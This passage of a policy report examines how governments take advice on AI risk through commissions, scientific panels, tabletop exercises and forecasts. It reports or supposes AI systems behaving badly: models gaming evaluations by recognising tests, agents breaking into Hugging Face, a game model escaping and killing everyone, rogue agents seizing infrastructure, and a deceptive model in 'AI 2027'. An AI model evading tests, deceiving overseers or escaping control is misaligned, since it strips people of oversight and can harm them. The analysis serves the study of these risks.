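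Officials have also left the most disputed ideas out of final texts. The American law concerns events that would severely harm civilisation or cause human extinction, and does not mention failure to reach a technological utopia. This is close to Cremer and Kemp's recommendation to separate the study of catastrophe from theories about the best possible future. The proposals that reached the Finnish ministry were also mild. The project considered making it an international crime to expose humanity to a risk of extinction, but decided against recommending it.

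The complaint about technology was fairer in 2021 than it is now. The Future of Life Institute, one of the centres founded in the 2010s, called in March 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models, and the scientists who warned about mirror life opposed creating it. Bans carry a response risk too. A worldwide halt to advanced AI would require monitoring large computing centres, and a government could abuse that power as it could other emergency measures.

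An intelligence chief now leads on AI in Washington, which gives some support to the fear that governments will treat AI mainly as a security matter. But the Trump administration has so far left most of the control to companies. This is nearly the opposite of the emergency state that Cremer and Kemp describe, though citizens have little say in either case.

It is unclear what citizens would choose if governments asked them. In one survey, only 23 per cent of respondents judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a disaster that killed almost everyone. The share rose to 50 per cent when the researchers prompted people to think about the long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when they asked people to assume that future life would be much better than today's. Shulman and Thornley take this as a sign that longtermist arguments could win over many more people. Cremer and Kemp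 observe that the answers depend heavily on how researchers frame the question. Both readings fit the numbers, and under either one, whoever writes the briefing papers for a citizens' panel could shift its result by a wide margin.

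## Commissions and international scientific panels

A government that wants one answer from many experts usually appoints a panel. The panel's founders decide who picks the members, who writes the draft and who can change the wording. They also decide whether members see secret material and whether any official has to reply. The atomic scientists of 1949 had presidential appointments, access to secret material and control of their own text, but Truman did not have to reply.

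Most choices about how to set up a commission or panel involve a trade-off. Members with access to intelligence can judge a danger better, but they can't publish all their reasons. Governments find it harder to disown a text they have approved, but approval takes time, and they may cut whatever embarrasses them.

### Standing advisers in Washington and Beijing

Dwight Eisenhower brought the President's Science Advisory Committee into the White House in November 1957, weeks after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Its members were mostly university scientists who served part-time, saw secret material and advised the president in confidence. Presidents listened to them partly because they kept quiet in public.

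That arrangement broke down under Nixon. Richard Garwin, a physicist on the committee, had led a confidential White House review of a planned supersonic airliner. In 1970 he testified to Congress against the aircraft. He did not disclose the review, but Nixon's staff still considered him disloyal, and other scientists who had advised the White House were publicly opposing Nixon's missile defences. Nixon abolished the committee in 1973. Congress restored a White House science office three years later, and today's council of outside advisers dates from 1990.

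The JASON group, founded in 1960, keeps more distance from the president. Its several dozen members are mainly academics with security clearances, who choose their own successors and spend part of each summer on studies that government agencies request. In 1995 they concluded that the United States could keep its nuclear weapons reliable without even very small test explosions. That August, Bill Clinton committed to a ban on tests of any size, though he also had assurances from the directors of the weapons laboratories. JASON is vulnerable because it depends on the agencies that commission its work. The Pentagon let its main contract with the group lapse in 2019, and the agency that maintains the nuclear warheads had to step in.

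JASON has also studied AI, and in January 2017 it told the Pentagon that most computer scientists thought talk of an existential threat from AI was uninformed. This was probably a fair account of opinion at the time, but six years later many of the field's leading researchers signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Even an accurate report of what a field believes can give officials a poor idea of what it will believe a few years later.

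China's Politburo has held regular study sessions since 2002. Party officials choose the subject and the expert lecturer, the members listen and discuss, and the general secretary closes with instructions. State media publish the general secretary's remarks but usually not the lecture, so outsiders can't compare his conclusions with the lecturer's advice.

When Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University lectured the Politburo on AI in April 2025, Xi called for self-reliance in chips and basic software, spoke of unprecedented risks, and asked for early warning and emergency response systems. Zheng's lecture may not have prompted the remarks about risk, since the Politburo had already heard a lecture on AI from Gao Wen of Peking University in October 2018, and the government had published its national AI plan in July 2017. Such lectures probably do more to show lower officials what the leadership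 cares about than to change the leadership's views.

### The American commission on AI

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence was short-lived and had an unusually clear plan for getting its proposals adopted. Congress created it in the defense act of August 2018. Senior members of six congressional committees, from both parties, picked 12 of the 15 commissioners, the defense secretary picked two, and the commerce secretary picked one. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief, was the chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, was the vice chair. Oracle, Microsoft, Google and Amazon's cloud business had people on the commission, according to Defense One (2021), which raised questions about whose interests it would serve.

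The act called for a report within six months, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Defense Authorization Act Creates New "Commission on AI"* (2018) noted. The 756-page final report came out in March 2021, but the commission began giving advice before then. Its staff, some of them on loan from government departments, drafted recommendations in batches, and the commissioners voted on them. At one meeting in 2020 they unanimously approved 35, according to Defense Daily's *National Security Commission Approves Latest AI Recommendations*.

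The law that created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence let it put secret findings in a classified annex. The commission, which described itself in its final report as committed to transparency, also tried to keep its ordinary meetings closed. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued, and a judge ordered the commission to announce its meetings, open them to the public and release its records.

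The commission wanted the armed forces and intelligence agencies to be ready to use AI throughout their work by 2025, and civilian funding for AI research to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. It also proposed a new academy to train digital experts for government service, a technology council under the vice president, more domestic chip manufacturing, and joint controls with the Netherlands and Japan on the sale of chipmaking machines to China.

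The commissioners opposed a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons, arguing that rivals would not comply with it. But they wanted the United States to affirm publicly that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. They put this recommendation to the president and Congress in writing more than three years before Biden and Xi affirmed a similar principle in Lima. The commission therefore has at least as good a claim to the idea as the Brookings-Tsinghua talks.

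### Writing the law for Congress

In FDD's *Thinking Forward After the NSCAI and CSC* (2023), the transcript of a discussion at a Washington think tank, Schmidt recalled asking a friend with a doctorate on commissions why they fail. The friend said most commissions write a nice report, everyone admires it, and then nothing happens. Representative Mike Gallagher, who co-chaired a similar commission on cybersecurity, added that politicians often use commissions to look busy.

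Schmidt's team decided to draft legislation as well as the report. Staff turned recommendations into amendments to the annual defence bill, and friendly members of Congress offered them. Representatives Elise Stefanik and Jim Langevin did much of this work. They had created the commission, according to Vote Smart's *Langevin, Stefanik Amendments on Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, so they had a personal reason to want it to succeed. Some of the commission's passages went into federal law word for word, according to a press report reposted by Newsio (2022).

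A busy legislator who agrees with a report still has to find someone to draft a clause and someone else to check that it fits existing law. The commission did both jobs in advance, which largely solved the problem of moving from identifying a danger to offering a policy option. Its members also owed their seats to the committees that would consider the text.

It is harder to say how much of the advice became law, since people have given several figures that measure different things.

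| Figure | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 19 recommendations | The commission's former spokesperson | Recommendations included in the defence act for fiscal 2021 |
| About two-thirds | Schmidt | The commission's draft legislation that reached the defence acts |
| Nearly a dozen | Defense Daily | Amendments in one House committee's bill for fiscal 2022, before the final vote |
| More than 190 laws | The Batch | Laws said to contain the commission's recommendations in 2021 alone |

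The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021) gives both the first and last figures. The last figure can't be right, because Congress passed fewer than 100 laws in 2021. It may count provisions or bills instead. Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Secure Several AI Commission Recommendations In HASC's FY '22 NDAA* is the source for the amendments.

The figure of 19 is more believable and has some independent support. During the House debate in December 2020, a speaker said that the bill carried out "a number of the provisions" from the group led by Schmidt and Work (Congressional Record, 2020). The commission had approved at least 35 recommendations by then, so the act can have included at most 54 per cent of them (19 of 35). The real share was lower, because there had been other batches. Many recommendations were meant for government departments and needed no law. Schmidt's two-thirds could still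 be correct, since he was counting only the text that his staff had drafted for Congress.

Gallagher's cybersecurity commission kept better records. National Security Archive's *Cyberspace Solarium Recommendations in FY21 National Defense Authorization Act* (2020) matches each recommendation to a section of the law in a table, so anyone can check it. Counting sections would overstate the commission's success, however, because one recommendation corresponds to seven sections of the act and another to four, which would make two successes look like 11.

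CSC 2.0, the cyber commission's successor body, judged in its *Annual Assessments* that 48 per cent of the commission's original 82 recommendations had been fully carried out in 2024, but only 35 per cent in 2025. The number fell from about 39 to 29, which means about a quarter of the recommendations that had counted as complete no longer did.

The AI commission doesn't appear to have a public scorecard like this, so one can only trace individual proposals. In 2020 it pressed Congress to set up a committee of Pentagon and intelligence officials to guide priorities in AI, according to Defense Daily's *AI Commission Urges Congress To Retain Key Recommendations*. Congress did create a committee on emerging technology, but the officials listed in Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021* all worked for the Pentagon, and the committee was to expire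 in October 2024. In December 2025 Congress ordered the Pentagon to create another one, the AI Futures Steering Committee, by April 2026. It must study where AI is heading and what the risks are, and report to Congress by January 31, 2027 (ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025)). The original proposal could be counted as a success, though on a stricter count Congress adopted half of it for less than four years and then had to start again.

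The defense act for fiscal 2022 also required the defense secretary to tell Congress whether the department would carry out each of the commission's recommendations that concerned it, and to give either a plan or a justification for refusing (Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2022*). Few advisory bodies are guaranteed such a reply. A department can ignore a report without consequence, but to refuse a proposal in writing, it must find a reason that a committee with power over its budget will accept. The following year's act included $75 million for carrying out the commission's recommendations.

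The larger proposals did less well. Civilian research funding never came near $32 billion, and neither the academy nor the vice president's council exists. Trump's June 2026 memorandum did order something like the digital reserve corps that the commission had proposed five years earlier. Congress passed chip subsidies in 2022 and the Dutch and Japanese agreed to export controls in 2023, but senators had introduced a subsidy bill in 2020, before the final report. Drafting the text seems to have worked best for modest changes inside the Pentagon that few people opposed, but it helped little when a proposal required large sums of money or a new institution.

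The commission closed in October 2021. Miller (2021) reported in *As National AI Panel Shuts Down, New Think Tank Emerges* that its team carried on in a new organisation that Schmidt funded himself.

### The military AI summits

The Dutch government announced the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain at a summit in The Hague in February 2023. Former South Korean foreign minister Yun Byung-se chaired it, and a Dutch think tank, the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, ran its secretariat. Unlike the American commission, which could work through Congress, it had no legislature to act on its proposals. Its members could publish whatever they agreed on, but no government had to respond.

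In September 2025 the commission published *Responsible by Design*. Its main idea is that armed forces should build legal and ethical requirements into an AI system from the first design, then keep checking that the system meets them through testing, use and retirement. An officer in combat has little chance of correcting a targeting program if its designers never considered how it would distinguish soldiers from civilians.

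Governments met again at A Coruña in Spain in February 2026, and 35 of the 85 present endorsed the summit's text. Britain, France, Germany, Canada, South Korea and Ukraine were among them, but the United States and China were not. About 60 countries had endorsed the texts of the 2023 and 2024 summits. The United States had backed both, and China had backed the first. The new text's greater detail may have put some governments off, but relations between Washington and its European allies had also become much worse.

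The governments that signed accepted human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command, thorough testing, and operator training. *Responsible by Design* supports the same principles, but most of them had appeared in some form at the earlier summits, before the commission reported. The resemblance is therefore poor evidence that the commission persuaded anyone. It probably contributed by explaining how a defence ministry could carry out principles these governments already accepted.

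The signatories also have no way of checking on one another. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors checked compliance with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned one Soviet missile but allowed another that looked the same from outside. The inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Nobody has a comparable instrument for AI. An inspector who examined a targeting system could not establish that it would behave in battle as its owner had promised. Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to take the lead in solving this problem, since diplomats can't.

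### The International AI Safety Report

Two other international bodies describe the science and leave commitments to governments. The older one began at the AI summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where governments asked for a shared account of what advanced AI can do and what risks it carries. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who helped convene the unofficial dialogues between Western and Chinese researchers, leads the work, and the British government's AI Security Institute helps run it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* in February.

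More than 100 experts contributed to the report. Specialists comment on early drafts. A full draft then goes to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel whose members are nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were among the companies that reviewed it. The writers use the comments they find appropriate. No government or company can veto a sentence, and the advisory panel gives "technical feedback only".

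The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations and leaves those decisions to governments. It describes an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may lock in measures that don't work, while one that waits for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. Leaving out recommendations makes it easier for countries with opposite views on regulation to take part, but ministers who read the report will still need other advice on what to sign.

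For the second edition, Bengio and colleagues concentrated on risks from the most capable systems and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the first edition had covered. They also warned that testing models before release had become less reliable, because models increasingly recognised when they were in a test and exploited loopholes in it. Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Officials who had read the warning had some reason to expect trouble with tests, though it did not point to that particular event.

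The list of countries that nominated advisers includes China but not the United States, although an American official advised on the first edition. Most of the companies whose models the writers assess are American.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Unlike the nuclear-war panel, it is to report every year. Secretary-General António Guterres chose 40 candidates from more than 2,600 applicants, and the General Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The members serve in a personal capacity. Their mandate excludes military uses of AI, which leaves those to gatherings like the one at A Coruña.

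The panel published a preliminary report on July 1, less than five months after the vote. In the 59-page report, its members warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's capabilities, according to IISD (2026). They also gave more space to who benefits from AI than Bengio's other team did, arguing that poorer countries would miss out on advances in medicine, farming and education unless governments invested in infrastructure and skills (Media Rights Agenda, *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*, 2026). This emphasis reflects the panel's membership. Its members come from every region, including many countries that build no advanced models but will be affected by them.

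The panel presented its findings in Geneva the following week at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which also cannot bind anyone. Fudan University describes the two as complementary, with the scientists supplying evidence and the dialogue giving governments a place to discuss policy.

Guterres was less restrained than the panel. According to the United Nations (2026), he told governments at the launch, "Do not wait," and said that nobody could now claim ignorance. Politicians can legitimately draw conclusions from a scientific report, but a government that dislikes Guterres's conclusions may start to treat the scientists as part of his campaign, particularly if it voted against them from the start.

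Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, with the journalist and Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa. He is an obvious choice for both jobs. The unofficial dialogues, the safety report and the UN panel all warn about losing control of AI, but these are not three independent opinions, because Bengio helped to lead all of them. Haas would call this an epistemic community, with the strengths and blind spots that come from its members knowing and agreeing with each other.

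### Broad agreement or speed

The UN panel aims to do for AI what the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for global warming, according to an AFP report on SpaceDaily. The two panels work very differently. The IPCC's scientists spend years writing long chapters and answering thousands of comments. Government delegates then meet for about a week to approve the summary line by line. One government can hold up a sentence for hours, but the scientists can refuse any change that contradicts their chapters.

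Governments use their power to change the summaries of Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports. In Berlin in 2014, delegates removed graphs of emissions by groups of richer and poorer countries from one summary, because the grouping might have weakened some countries' position in climate negotiations. The graphs stayed in the full report, which far fewer ministers read.

In return, the climate panel gets a text that nearly every government has accepted in detail. But their acceptance commits them to less than it seems. In October 2018, governments approved a summary on the effects of 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at the climate talks in Poland, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the report it summarized.

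| | Climate panel | International AI Safety Report | UN AI panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of governments | They nominate authors and approve the summary | They nominate advisers, who comment on a draft | They approve the members |
| Final say on wording | Governments for the summary, within limits set by the scientists | The chair and writers | The panel's members |
| Time between main reports | Five to eight years | About a year | A year |
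| American position in 2026 | Trump ordered withdrawal in January | Not among the nominating countries | Voted against the members |

For AI, a gap of several years between reports would make the exercise almost pointless. Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier, which is at least a threefold increase. If that pace held, a six-month-old figure for task length would be too low by a factor of about 1.7, and a three-year-old figure by a factor of 27. The earth warms by roughly 0.2°C in a decade, so a climate report from eight years ago is still mostly right. Even a yearly report may be too slow for AI, and Bengio's team published two short updates between the first and second editions of its report.

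The American position counts against the usual argument for the slower method of line-by-line approval, which is that governments will not act on findings they had no part in approving. The United States had a say over every line of the climate summaries, and Trump still ordered it to leave the climate panel. He has also kept his distance from both AI bodies, where no government controls the text. Line-by-line approval does not seem to keep a government from leaving if it objects to the whole undertaking, though it might win over one that is undecided about the science.

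Government approval would be more useful for definitions than for findings about what AI can do. The United States and China have a channel for reporting AI incidents but have not agreed on what counts as an incident. A definition does not go out of date in six months, and it is of little use unless both governments accept the exact wording. Scientists could draft one in a few weeks, and delegates could negotiate it for as long as they wanted while the yearly reports continued without their involvement.

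For now, the Trump administration is getting its scientific assessment from Americans. Clayton's task force commissioned a study from the president's science council. The study covers some of the same dangers as the international reports, but the president chose the council's members.

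## Scenario exercises and forecasts

Scientific panels summarise existing evidence, but there is none on how a government would cope with AI agents that had spread around the world out of anyone's control. Advisers can invent a scenario and ask officials to play it through, or ask forecasters how likely it is, though people often use one method when they need the other.

### How a tabletop exercise works

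In a tabletop exercise, participants take government positions and decide how to respond to an invented crisis. The organisers write a scenario in two or more stages and prepare the briefings that staff would give their bosses. An expert explains the crisis, a facilitator chairs the meeting, and note-takers record the argument. The organisers then reveal the next stage, in which the crisis has usually worsened. They sometimes end by asking participants what governments could have done beforehand.

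Players may discover that a plan doesn't exist, that two departments each expect the other to lead, or that nobody has the legal power to give an order everyone wants to give. They also learn a shared vocabulary and meet people they may need later. But nobody can use an exercise to estimate how likely its scenario is. Players face a runaway AI because somebody wrote one into the script, which could happen even if the real danger were zero.

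Governments don't always fix the problems that exercises reveal. Between January and August 2019, the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, which simulated a flu pandemic starting in China and killing 586,000 Americans. Officials found that agencies were confused about who was in charge and that the country couldn't quickly produce enough protective equipment. When Covid arrived a few months later, the US response had much the same problems.

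### The White House exercise of 2022 and Intelligence Rising

Jake Sullivan began preparing the American government for artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2022, the year ChatGPT was released. AGI roughly means AI that can do almost any mental task at least as well as a person. Sullivan told TIME (*The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*) that officials met in the White House Situation Room to work out what the United States and China might do, "playing them against each other to see how the race might unfold". The officials came from the Departments of Defense, State, Energy and Commerce, the White House science office and the office of the director of national intelligence.

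The details and results are classified, so outsiders can't tell whether the meetings changed any decision. In The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy* (January 2026), an interviewer asked Sullivan whether any scenario had let companies' interests win out over the government's. Sullivan replied that the scenarios had assumed American limits on chip exports would stay in place, and called this perhaps "a failure of imagination on my part". By then Trump had agreed to let Nvidia sell China its second most powerful chip, with the government taking 25 per cent.

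People in office can easily forget that their successors may reverse their policies. A chip company's lobbyist or a former Republican official might have thought of that possibility, but Sullivan has not mentioned any outside participants, and secrecy would have made them harder to invite.

Outsiders run a similar game called Intelligence Rising, in which teams play the American and Chinese governments and the leading AI companies. Its facilitators had run 43 games by 2024. A TIME reporter watched 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers play a game in Paris. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator told the players that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. Nobody spent anything on safety research that turn. When the game reached 2027, one team released a powerful model without being sure it was safe, and the model improved itself,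 escaped and killed everyone.

The rules assume that very powerful AI will arrive within a few years and will probably be dangerous, so the game's ending isn't evidence for either assumption. Ross Gruetzemacher, the moderator, said he wanted players to leave with a more visceral sense of how fast things can go wrong. A government shouldn't treat a game designed to convey urgency as a neutral test of whether urgency is justified. The players' behaviour is more interesting because the rules didn't force them to neglect safety research. But they knew they were playing a game, which makes it easier to take risks.

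### RAND's loss-of-control exercise

The think tank RAND has run the largest known series of games about AGI. According to RAND's Rich Girven, the series included 52 sessions in about a year, using nine scenarios and totaling more than 1,400 player hours. RAND calls them "Day After" exercises, after a method its researchers developed earlier for other security problems. The games are short so that many different groups can play.

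*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, starting in spring 2025. In each run, 10 to 16 people meet for two hours, without preparation, and play the cabinet members of the Principals Committee. The facilitator plays the national security adviser. In the scenario, a cyberattack by an unknown attacker has taken over driverless vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems, and 26 people are dead in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The agents have spread worldwide and are taking over factories, and their goals are unknown.

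The players' advice depended mostly on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to stop Beijing from moving elsewhere, for instance against Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a coalition that included China. If they blamed an AI, they needed China's help quickly to lock down networks. A government can hardly mobilise against a country while asking for its help, so a wrong guess about the attacker in the first days could rule out the right response.

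Players therefore looked for steps that would help no matter who was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and protecting military communications. All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines, but they doubted that the government knew which machines were vulnerable or could get the manufacturers, some of them abroad, to act in time. They also wanted a back channel to Beijing, set up before any crisis. The two groups that discussed the public couldn't agree on what to ask people to do. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous robots, while others feared civilians would wreck machines the country needed for its recovery.

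Part of the main finding came from the design, because the organisers withheld the attacker's identity and the players were bound to want it. The players worked out for themselves that the responses were incompatible, so that part is more informative. The players were also less senior than their roles suggest. Analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled 33 of the 50 places across the four runs. One group had only one current or former official among its 12 members, although another consisted entirely of such officials.

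RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) had concluded that the government lacked a plan and called for emergency protocols, without reporting on the Robot Insurgency game. The game added a list of specific things officials would ask for and not get. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents, but no public evidence links it to the players' request.

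RAND may repeat the scenario with players who can identify the attacker quickly or who have a ready-made plan to criticise. That would be closer to an experiment. If the new groups still made incompatible recommendations, faster attribution would seem less worth investing in than the first players thought.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes similar exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. The organisers based the exercises on Yoshua Bengio's International AI Safety Report, which makes no recommendations, so the officials had to work out what its findings might require of them.

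Canada's Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, co-hosted a full-day exercise in spring 2025, according to CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*. A government co-host at least gives the findings a recipient, whereas a think tank that runs a game alone still has to find an official who will act on them.

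### RAND's five problems

An exercise usually focuses on one danger, and a policy that reduces that danger can increase another. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, RAND's Jim Mitre (2025) gave a Senate subcommittee a list meant to help it consider the dangers together. He asked the senators what the government would do if a company announced a model that could replace a million of the world's best programmers at the touch of a button. Michael Rounds, who chaired the subcommittee, co-signed the letter in November 2026 urging Clayton's task force to use AI to repair software.

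| Problem | What could happen |
|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | One country gets a sudden, decisive advantage, such as a cyberattack that leaves its victim unable to retaliate |
| Systemic shifts | Power moves to the countries that adopt AI best, whoever invented it |
| Empowered nonexperts | AI explains to amateurs how to make dangerous weapons |
| Artificial entities | An AI system acts on its own and resists being switched off |
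| Instability | Fear of losing the race leads a government to attack first |

In an interview with RAND, Mitre gave two examples of the trade-offs. A crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project would make sense to someone worried about American leadership, but it could provoke China into racing and make the world less stable. A moratorium would keep a rogue AI from escaping, but it might let China or another country get ahead and perhaps weaponise the technology.

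Unlike Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds, this list doesn't require officials to guess which future is coming. However, it doesn't weight the problems, so someone who fears a Chinese wonder weapon and someone who fears a rogue AI can both work through it carefully and reach opposite policies. To choose between those policies, a president would need some idea of how likely each problem is and how soon it might arrive.

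### The weaknesses of AGI forecasts

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods for predicting when AGI will arrive. It found that surveys, prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power had all moved towards earlier dates. Their agreement is some evidence for those earlier dates, but every method has serious problems.

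Forecasters often predict different milestones. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. The median date for the full automation of work was 2116. Changing the wording of a question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. The survey appeared in a journal in October 2025, about two years after the researchers answered it, which is a long delay because AI changes quickly.

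No one has a track record of forecasting AGI, because it hasn't arrived. Someone who predicts next year's AI test scores well may be poor at predicting events decades away. One analysis of 95 older predictions could not distinguish experts' forecasts from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had failed. Few people build the influential forecasting models based on computing power, and hardly anyone outside that group has tried to reproduce their results.

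Forecasters also depend on tests that become less useful as models improve. GPT-3 got about 43 per cent on a broad test of expert knowledge introduced in 2020. By 2023 GPT-4 had reached 86.4 per cent, and later models' scores were so close that the test barely distinguished between them. Companies can influence the measurements too. OpenAI funded a difficult mathematics test and had access to most of its problems, without the knowledge of the mathematicians who wrote them.

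Sarma and colleagues want forecasting bodies to be independent of the companies whose futures they predict, but AI models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the draft of their review. The researchers checked every citation because the models had sometimes invented them. They saw no sign that the errors pushed the analysis in one direction, but acknowledged that the models might all miss the same things.

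The most practical suggestion is to make forecasts conditional. A minister who hears that an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening learns little about what to do. It would help more to know that the chance is 20 per cent under the current policy and 12 per cent under another. A further suggestion is that governments decide in advance which developments would make them change their plans, such as an AI system that completes weeks-long software projects by itself, or AI automating more than half of AI research.

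### Calibration and overconfident officials

Even a conditional forecast is useful only if the forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025) found that when national security officials gave statements a 90 per cent chance of being true, only about 60 per cent of those statements were true.

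Overconfidence worsens a forecaster's Brier score, a common measure of accuracy. The score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0, so lower scores are better. Officials who say 90 per cent and are right 60 per cent of the time have an average score of 0.6 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.9 − 0)², or 0.33. They would have scored better, at 0.25, by answering 50 per cent every time, which expresses no view either way.

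A good adviser has to be well calibrated and also able to separate the likely cases from the unlikely ones. If it rains on 30 per cent of days, someone who forecasts a 30 per cent chance every morning is perfectly calibrated but can't tell anyone when to carry an umbrella.

The figures on officials come from *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, by the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman (2025). He collected more than 60,000 judgements about the present and the future from about 1,900 military and civilian officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners, including students at the American National War College. Scholars had disagreed about whether such officials were less prone to bias than the public. Friedman found that they shared the public's common biases and were especially prone to false positives, meaning that they tended to accept untrue statements. Officials with this tendency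 might believe too many warnings, and too many assurances that a plan will work.

When officials make real decisions, they have colleagues, intelligence reports and sometimes more time than a survey gives them. These could correct their mistakes or just make them more confident. Friedman also found that two minutes of training significantly improved the officials' judgements. Training this short would be easy to introduce, but its effect may not last until the next crisis. Officials can also practise only on questions whose answers can be checked, which rules out human extinction.

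### Experts and superforecasters on extinction

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, biology and other risks, and 89 superforecasters, people with unusually good records on short-term questions about world events. It wanted to see what happens when people with different strengths argue about these risks. For four months, the participants made predictions in teams, explained their reasons and tried to persuade one another, with prizes as an incentive.

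The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster at 1 per cent. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3 per cent and 0.38 per cent. After months of argument, neither group had changed the other's estimates much. A government considering a programme to reduce AI risk could therefore estimate the benefit to be about eight times larger if it used the experts' forecast rather than the superforecasters'.

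It isn't obvious which group an official should believe. The experts knew more about the dangers, but some had chosen their careers because they were worried about them. The superforecasters' better records came from questions with many precedents, which human extinction doesn't have. The experts did slightly better on one early check. They had given an 8.6 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, compared with the superforecasters' 2.3 per cent, and AI systems reached it in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated progress, and the experts' better forecast about mathematics doesn't show which group is right about extinction.

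### The Vice President and "AI 2027"

JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read "AI 2027", which had come out the month before. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked on forecasting at OpenAI. He and four co-authors describe, month by month, how a fictional American company automates its own research. China steals one of its models, so neither country wants to slow down. The company's researchers then find signs that their newest model is deceiving them, and a committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using it. In one ending the committee keeps using it, and AI wipes out humanity in 2030. In the other it switches to safer models, and a few people end up with enormous power.

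The case for writing such a story is much the same as for a tabletop exercise. Kokotajlo and his colleagues had to decide who would sit on the committee, what its members would know and when they would learn it, details that general warnings about loss of control leave out. Critics could also point to the step they found implausible, such as AI speeding up its own development or China stealing a model. Sullivan has advised safety researchers to describe disasters in this kind of detail.

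Adding detail to a scenario makes it more convincing but less likely. If each of ten steps has an 80 per cent chance of following from the ones before, the whole scenario has a chance of 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent. Readers rarely do this calculation. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how likely it was that Washington and Moscow would break off relations the next year. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and a break in relations would follow. The second scenario can't be more likely, because it is only one way the break could happen, but the forecasters rated it more than three times as likely.

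"AI 2027" is named after the single year its authors considered most likely for the crucial advances, but their median estimates were later. An official who remembers only the title may think they were wrong if nothing dramatic happens by the end of 2027.

Sarma and colleagues also point out that forecasts can influence the events they predict, as when chipmakers treated Moore's law, a prediction of steady progress, as a target. The scenario "AI 2027" might persuade one official to slow AI development before AI becomes uncontrollable and another to speed it up before China takes the lead.

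Vance's comments suggest that the race with China weighed heavily with him. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. That was less dismissive than his speech in Paris three months earlier, where he said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". But he was answering a columnist, not setting policy, and he has not publicly credited "AI 2027" with changing his mind about anything.

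The story is a better guide to which decisions might arise than to when they might arise or how likely they are. Vance now sits on Clayton's task force, which could stage the committee's vote as an exercise to find out what information and legal powers the committee's members would lack. The task force would need other sources to estimate how likely such a vote is.

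## Staff moves, funding and conflicts of interest

Kokotajlo and his colleagues had to hope that somebody like Vice President Vance would read "AI 2027", whereas an expert who takes a government job can write the vice president's briefing. Experts also leave government for AI companies, and charities and companies pay for much of the research that officials read. These moves and this funding give officials information they could hardly get otherwise, but it often comes from people with a reason to prefer one answer.

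### Fellowships, loans and think tanks

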